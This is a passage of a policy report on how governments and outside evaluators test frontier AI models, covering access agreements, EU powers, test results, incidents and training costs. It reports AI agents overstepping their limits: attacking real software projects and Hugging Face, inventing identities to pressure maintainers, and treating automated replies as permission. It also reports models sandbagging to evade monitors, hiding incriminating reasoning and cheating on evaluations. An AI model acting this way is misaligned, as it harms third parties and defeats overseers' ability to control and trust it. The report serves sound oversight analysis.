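| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
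| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These arrangements give deeper access to OpenAI than any that NIST has announced for CAISI. Apollo will examine training data, the rewards that models received and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can take samples from different stages of the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce will read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

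OpenAI still decides much of what the evaluators see. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. Apollo will have to take much of this on trust, since it can't judge OpenAI's reasons for withholding information it hasn't seen.

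The publication rules also restrict what Apollo can report. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a model once switched off a monitoring system. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them what the employee said.

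Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the kind of model that broke into the Medicare portal. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms do not mention any government body. But Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined, so a refusal could at least embarrass the company.

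Critics say OpenAI has retreated from its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee with a complaint. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

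OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Some limits are reasonable, because each additional outsider with full access to a company's systems could leak its secrets. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, welcomed the programme because the evaluators are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he agreed that it fell short of the promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points out that OpenAI was also under political pressure, having accepted independent assessments in an accord with the White House that autumn.

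The evaluators differ in how much they depend on the companies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Transluce takes none for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with a large commercial partnership could lose that business, as well as its access, by publishing an awkward finding.

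If both programmes go ahead as planned, METR will have seen training records or other internal evidence at two rival companies. That may let METR compare the companies' unreleased models in more depth than CAISI can, a job that advocates of public testing expected governments to do. If METR's agreements stop it from publishing the details, as they could, governments would have to rely on its judgement or persuade companies to show officials the same evidence.

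### Access by law in the European Union

The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can require documents and, if these are not enough, run its own evaluation of a model. A company that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

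*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, at any level that the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. In urgent cases, when there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens full proceedings.

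The Commission can also tell the company to disable any logging that would track the Commission's access to the model. Otherwise, a developer hosting a test can see the testers' questions, and could learn what they suspect or train later models to do well on those questions. Testers who need the developer's consent can only request this protection.

The process gives a company some warning. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before an evaluation. It may carry out an evaluation if documents are not enough to judge whether a company is complying with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. Any request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal testing and safeguards.

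The regulation lets the Commission appoint outside experts but requires it to consider whether they have had contracts with any model developer in the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert. The requirement protects experts' independence, but it may make the best-informed people harder to use. Someone who has just spent four months inside OpenAI would know what to ask for, but their organisation would have had an agreement with OpenAI.

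The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), the day the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests.

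The EU AI Office asked developers of leading models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The office wrote to them after it judged that the documents they had volunteered about that summer's hacking incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A body without legal powers could only have accepted those documents or asked again.

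It is less clear how much the companies were required to answer. Mondaq describes requests to model makers as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these requests were titled "Simple request for information". For other AI systems, a simple request carries no duty to reply. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building secure facilities to test models itself and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. Until those facilities are ready, the Commission may not be able to use all the access it can demand.

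### Whether the law covers unreleased models

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that many of a developer's duties may therefore not cover a model still in testing, as the model that attacked Hugging Face was. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to that summer's incidents.

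A narrow reading would leave the Commission with strong powers over products but weak ones over internal models, which outsiders know least about. The Commission might still obtain some of the relevant records while evaluating a released model, since the company could have used the same training methods and monitoring for both. Staff can also report concerns through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which could give officials some of what evaluators learn from talking to employees, without the company having to approve the conversation.

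American state laws give governments less direct access. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws require only summaries of the risks. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law also covers model development and will require annual third-party audits starting in 2028. Auditors could see records that a summary leaves out, but officials would depend on what the auditors chose to report. A model in use in late 2026 will also probably be obsolete before the first audit.

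A state can also get information by suing. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees answer questions under oath, whether or not the company has approved them as contacts. California may therefore obtain records that OpenAI can withhold from its embedded evaluators, but it would get them long after the incidents, and a judge may keep trade secrets sealed.

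## What government testing has found

By December 2026, government testers had found faults that developers did not know about in their own AI products. They had also published at least two results that conflicted with what a developer said about its own model. More often, they confirmed what developers had already announced.

When government testers confirm a company's account of its model, they add little to what is known about the model, but officials no longer have to rely on the company's word. Testers can also add to the account by measuring something the company had not measured or had not published. When they contradict the account, they give officials a reason to doubt the company's other claims. Contradictions may be more common than the published record suggests, because a company that receives an institute's results before release can correct its account first, so that the published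 versions agree.

### Hacking tests that confirmed the companies' warnings

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as exceptionally good at hacking. UK AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had captured the whole network, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

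In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had failed to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so officials could compare two rival companies' models on the same test, as advocates of public testing had hoped.

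Nobody was defending either network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no attack route planted by its builders.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
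|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a technical fault stopped a twelfth) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that the behaviour of both Astra models supported OpenAI's view that they had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had announced that rating for GPT-6 Astra in September, three months before UK AISI published these results.

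The results only partly support OpenAI's claim that Astra could break into many well-protected systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security team was there to respond. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

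### What testers added to the companies' accounts

UK AISI's research on persuasion went beyond the risks that companies had chosen to track. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its main safety framework. That December, AISI announced that *Science* had published its study of how conversational AI persuades people. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to argue in a particular way, made more difference than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

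The participants were paid, and people might give a chatbot less attention at home. Outsiders also can't see the companies' unpublished research, so they can't rule out that the companies already knew some of this. It is easier to show that testers found something new when the developer admits it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then showed that they could. The attack required knowledge of both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and the team included experts in each. Government testers have also found weaknesses in several companies' safeguards against misuse.

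CAISI's work on chemistry took longer. CAISI announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, in February 2025. Scale published the first result, DualChem, 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

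The models were poor at judging danger, and their ratings of how serious a question was often differed from experts'. They usually answered even when they had identified possible harmful uses. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this. These results cover the whole industry and do not test any one company's claim. They also don't show how much a model would help a real attacker, because a person who gets a correct answer may still be unable to carry out the work.

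The partnership makes CAISI depend on industry in another way. Scale built the test and announced the results, and Meta, which also develops models, has owned 49% of Scale since 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. Because the questions are secret, developers can't train their models on the answers, which should keep the test useful for longer.

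### When testers disagreed with the developer

In September 2026, UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra appeared to conflict with OpenAI's account of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. OpenAI had run both models on its own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol.

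UK AISI gave the models a security exercise in a simulation and checked whether they attacked targets outside it. It looked especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

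Both sets of figures can be right. Sol may have behaved worse on average in ordinary coding, while Astra was more likely to take unauthorised actions when they would help it finish a hard task. UK AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block Astra's attacks. A more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so the completion rate partly measures ability. But UK AISI found more unauthorised attack activity by Astra overall, which suggests that ability doesn't fully explain the difference.

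In OpenAI's favour, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It then received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even though it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. UK AISI's results contradict the general claim that Astra stays within scope better than Sol, but they do not show that OpenAI's measurements were wrong. Before UK AISI published, OpenAI added a warning to its document that finding no failures in some settings does not establish that a model is reliable in others.

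CAISI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disagreed about how capable DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI evaluated it in April 2026 on nine sets of tasks, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics, and concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

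| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% |
| Competition mathematics, OTIS-AIME (public) | 97% | 92% |
| Rewriting software in another language (CAISI's own, unpublished) | 44% | 60% |
| Hacking challenges (assembled by CAISI) | 32% | 46% |

The models were nearly level on the science questions, and DeepSeek's was ahead in mathematics. It fell behind on tests missing from DeepSeek's own report. Developers usually report the tests on which their models do well, and the questions in a public test may have been in a model's training data. CAISI estimated that Opus 4.6 had about three times the DeepSeek model's odds of solving a given task across all nine sets.

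An American agency has an interest in finding a Chinese model inferior, but CAISI took steps that make bias a less likely explanation for its results. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where it could compare costs. CAISI could do all this without DeepSeek's cooperation because the company had published the model's weights.

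### Credit in the companies' own documents

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they and outsiders tested it. In July 2026, Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. Both cards listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

UK AISI has much more money and staff than CAISI, so it probably does find more. But two cards are a small sample, and companies decide what goes into them. CAISI may have reported findings privately, or the government may have classified them. In 2025, CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed.

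CAISI has also published little. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of its publications includes only a handful, among them two joint tests with UK AISI in late 2024 and two evaluations of DeepSeek models. The White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments, but some of its work has still reached the public through UK AISI, which published a joint assessment with CAISI the next month. That assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

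### What classified knowledge adds

In November 2024, the US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring together specialists from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other agencies. The plan relied on AI testers to get the best performance out of a model and on weapons specialists to recognize which of its answers mattered.

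If a model explains a step in making a nuclear weapon, a company employee can compare the answer with published textbooks, but may have no way of knowing whether the textbooks are wrong or leave out something crucial. A weapons scientist can tell whether the answer would help. A company could hire retired weapons scientists, but they could not legally share what they know with colleagues who lack clearance.

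The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying questions from ordinary ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Agency experts wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could use it without learning the secrets behind it, and the company built a filter from it.

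Governments usually rely on developers' expertise, but in this case Anthropic relied on the nuclear agency's. Anthropic could test whether its filter recognised the warning signs, but it had to trust the agency that they were the right ones. Outsiders cannot judge how much TRAINS or the nuclear agency has discovered, because both would keep their most important findings secret.

### Models that recognise or outgrow the tests

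In April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent named the organisation, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. UK AISI considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results. Astra might have behaved better because it suspected that someone was watching, or worse because it thought it could not harm any real people.

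Models can also hide what they can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings make a low score less reassuring, though they do not show that Astra hides its abilities without instructions to do so. High scores can also mislead, because a model that cheats may score well without having the skill the testers meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

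Tests can also become too easy within months. UK AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

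The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task to keep its results comparable. On the simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million. Without the lower limit, models succeed so often on the shorter tasks that the institute cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. With the limit, it can compare models, but it underestimates what they could do with more tokens.

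Zero Energy was supposed to solve this problem. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Testers can still compare models that always succeed by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per attempt, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But because GPT-5.6 Sol always failed the test and both Astra models always passed, testers can't tell from it how much more difficult a network the Astra models could have handled. IFP's assumption that tests stay useful for many years does not hold for hacking.

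### When the government's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AI agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet for up to three days. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

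Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' hacking filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led an agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not explain what internet use was allowed. The software developer Simon Willison considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters.

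The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered these risks quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, though it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which an outside partner's exercises accidentally connected Anthropic's models to the internet after the models had been told they had no access. Government testers were therefore no better than a leading developer at containing the models, even though this was part of their job.

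The incident still revealed something new about Mythos 5. The institute had never seen a model deceive real people in this way without being told to, although it could not tell when, or whether, the agents understood that their targets were real. It later studied why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Its September tests of Astra showed how testers can use past incidents to look for the same fault in other models. UK AISI acknowledged that this method cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

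### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

According to Help Net Security, Hugging Face disclosed in July that AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking tests. METR, rather than a government institute, independently investigated how the agents had behaved.

The investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held. A government institute with the same records might have been able to do the same work, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI had the legal power to demand those records. UK AISI also said it would work with METR on an independent review of its own July incident, which would make a private organisation the outside reviewer of failed tests by both a developer and a government.

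## Training costs, secrecy and public computing power

The cost of training a leading AI model has been more than tripling every year, and developers have been publishing less about how they do it. Testing a finished model still costs very little by comparison, and outsiders can download and study models that are only months behind the best. But neither helps a government much in checking a company's claims about how it trained its newest model or how far AI has sped up its own research, so the government still depends on what the company tells it.

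### The growth of training costs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5. Cost rises more slowly because chips keep improving. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year, which roughly accounts for the difference (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

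An earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) was lower. They added up spending on hardware, energy and staff, and found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up 2–6% of the total. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Over six years, costs would rise about 190-fold at the lower rate and 1,800-fold at the higher one. The two estimates cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't prove that growth has sped up.

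Besides training, the companies pay for computing to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as CAISI's annual $10 million in a little over two hours.

Governments could still get chips if they chose to pay for them. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power, although their share is growing.

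### Estimating a secret training run

Outsiders can estimate how much computing a training run took if they know how many parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each token and how many tokens are in its training data. The usual rule is to multiply these two numbers together and then by six. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, is the same.

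Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, now rarely publish either number. In a table published in May 2026, Epoch AI gives an estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, which it rates "likely", and estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, both from 2025, which it rates "speculative". It gives none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. Secrecy is probably the main reason, but the table also lacks figures for two open models from 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, so Epoch may not have worked out some of the estimates yet.

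In July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the 5-fold trend had held, somebody should have done a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then. Perhaps a company did so without disclosing it, or companies may have put the extra computing into other things, such as letting models reason for longer. It's hard for outsiders to tell, so the evidence for the trend is much stronger up to 2025 than for 2026.

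This matters for the law as well as for forecasting. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. Epoch's guess for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. GPT-5 would also count as a frontier model in California if the true figure were 52% higher, and an official would have to ask OpenAI to find out whether it is.

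The companies' stocks of chips are nearly as uncertain. The standard unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company.

### Falling transparency scores

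The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers tell the public. Its team, based mostly at American universities, scores each company out of 100, with one point for each type of information it discloses adequately, such as the sources of training data, the energy used in training and the names of outside evaluators. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven companies reported on their own practices. The team gathered the information itself for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

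The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in method. Stanford University (2025) cautions that the team changed its criteria for the 2025 edition, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that several indicators were made harder to satisfy. The set of companies changed too. Among companies scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Tougher criteria might account for a loss of 5 or 6 points, but probably not 29. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer,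 disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM was not competing to build the most capable model. The five largest American developers in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

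None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model. Without that information, outside testers can't tell how much of a model's high score on a public test comes from memorization. Unpublished tests like CAISI's avoid this problem, but somebody has to write them and keep them secret.

The index covers only public disclosure. A company with a score of 14 could in principle show a government everything, and a score of 60 doesn't guarantee that a company will answer an official's most important question.

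### Public machines

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have tried to give researchers outside the companies more computing power.

| Programme | What it provides | Plans announced by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States) | Since January 2024, a pilot has offered researchers time on federal computers, plus credits and tools from companies | A federal task force proposed a full version in 2023, at $2.6 billion over six years |
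| AI Research Resource (Britain) | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge | Twenty times the capacity by 2030 |
| AI factories (European Union) | Supercomputers and technical help at 19 sites; the JUPITER machine in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each |
| Genesis Mission (United States) | A platform to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories | Solstice, a machine with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, at Argonne National Laboratory |

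Few of these programmes exist to check companies' claims. The American research resource mainly serves academics, and the European factories also serve start-ups. President Trump's order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission to speed up research in areas such as energy and national security. It gave the Department of Energy until August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to take part, so government scientists may do much of this work with the developers' own models. The British government did plan for testing, and in 2023 it promised UK AISI priority access to its machines.

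The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each of Isambard-AI's chips does roughly the work of one H100, so Colossus 2 has about 275 times Isambard-AI's computing power.

The next table shows how long each machine would need to repeat some past training runs, using Epoch's estimates of how much computation each run took. It assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and averages 40% of that during training.

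| Training run | Operations | All of Isambard-AI | All of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026, open) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 31 days | 2.7 hours |
| GPT-4 (March 2023, closed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 months | 10 hours |
| Grok 4 (July 2025, closed) | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 7.3 years | 10 days |

These times are optimistic for both machines. They leave out failed attempts and the experiments before a final run, and no engineer could spread a small run efficiently over 1.5 million chips. Isambard-AI's other users would also lose access to it for a month. Still, Britain has enough computing power to train something the size of a good open model from early 2026, though not enough to repeat Grok 4's training and check what xAI says about it.

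A machine of that size is much more useful for studying existing models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 16 chips can hold one copy with memory left over to run it, and the whole machine could run about 340 copies at once. Researchers could use them to look for patterns of activity linked to deception, or retrain a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. They could also train small models with deliberate faults to check whether their tests detect those faults.

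If the Department of Energy completes Solstice, the American government could then do fairly large training runs of its own, provided it used the machine for that instead of for physics and chemistry. Each Solstice chip has a bit more computing power than two H100s, so the machine would have about a seventh as much as Colossus 2.

### Whether testing stays cheap

The case that governments will catch up rests partly on the premise that checking a claim takes far fewer resources than building a model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested part of this premise in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running models on three public tests, in science, mathematics and software engineering, by multiplying the number of tokens the models used by the lowest market prices between April 2024 and November 2025.

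They found that the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 every year, but the cost of running the best current model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 every year. Both can happen because newer models are often larger and reason at much greater length before they answer. If the price of computing falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, that score costs 10 times as much as the old one.

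The range of 3 to 18 is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so it is rough. The same paper found that the average cost across all models of running the software engineering test had stayed about flat, though for some models it had reached thousands of dollars.

Testers' costs also start very low. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices, so ten attempts cost about $850. The table projects that figure at both ends of the range, next to a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion now and whose cost follows Epoch's trend.

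| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, rising 3 times a year | $850 | $2,550 | $7,650 | $23,000 |
| Ten attempts, rising 18 times a year | $850 | $15,300 | $275,000 | $5 million |
| Training run, rising 3.5 times a year | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $12 billion | $43 billion |

Even in the worst case, the test would cost about 0.01% as much as the training run. But that is still $5 million, half of CAISI's annual appropriation, for one exercise with one model. Checking a model could therefore stay very cheap relative to building it and still become too expensive for a public body whose budget doesn't grow.

 

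The worst case is unlikely to last, though. UK AISI's attempts at Zero Energy cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. Costs can fall when a model learns to solve a problem in fewer steps.

The cost of testing for rare failures is harder to reduce. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 300 attempts without a failure, which would cost $25,500 at $85 each. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts and $255,000, and 0.01% takes 30,000 attempts and more than $2.5 million. The cost of searching a company's records depends on how much the company uses its models. OpenAI's review of its own agents' activity cost more than $500,000 a day.

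Rising costs also affect who can test AI systems. Gundlach and colleagues say that these costs strain small academic groups and have helped private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis grow. They also say that these firms keep some of their data private. A well-funded public institute could publish the kind of data that the firms withhold.

### Models anyone can download

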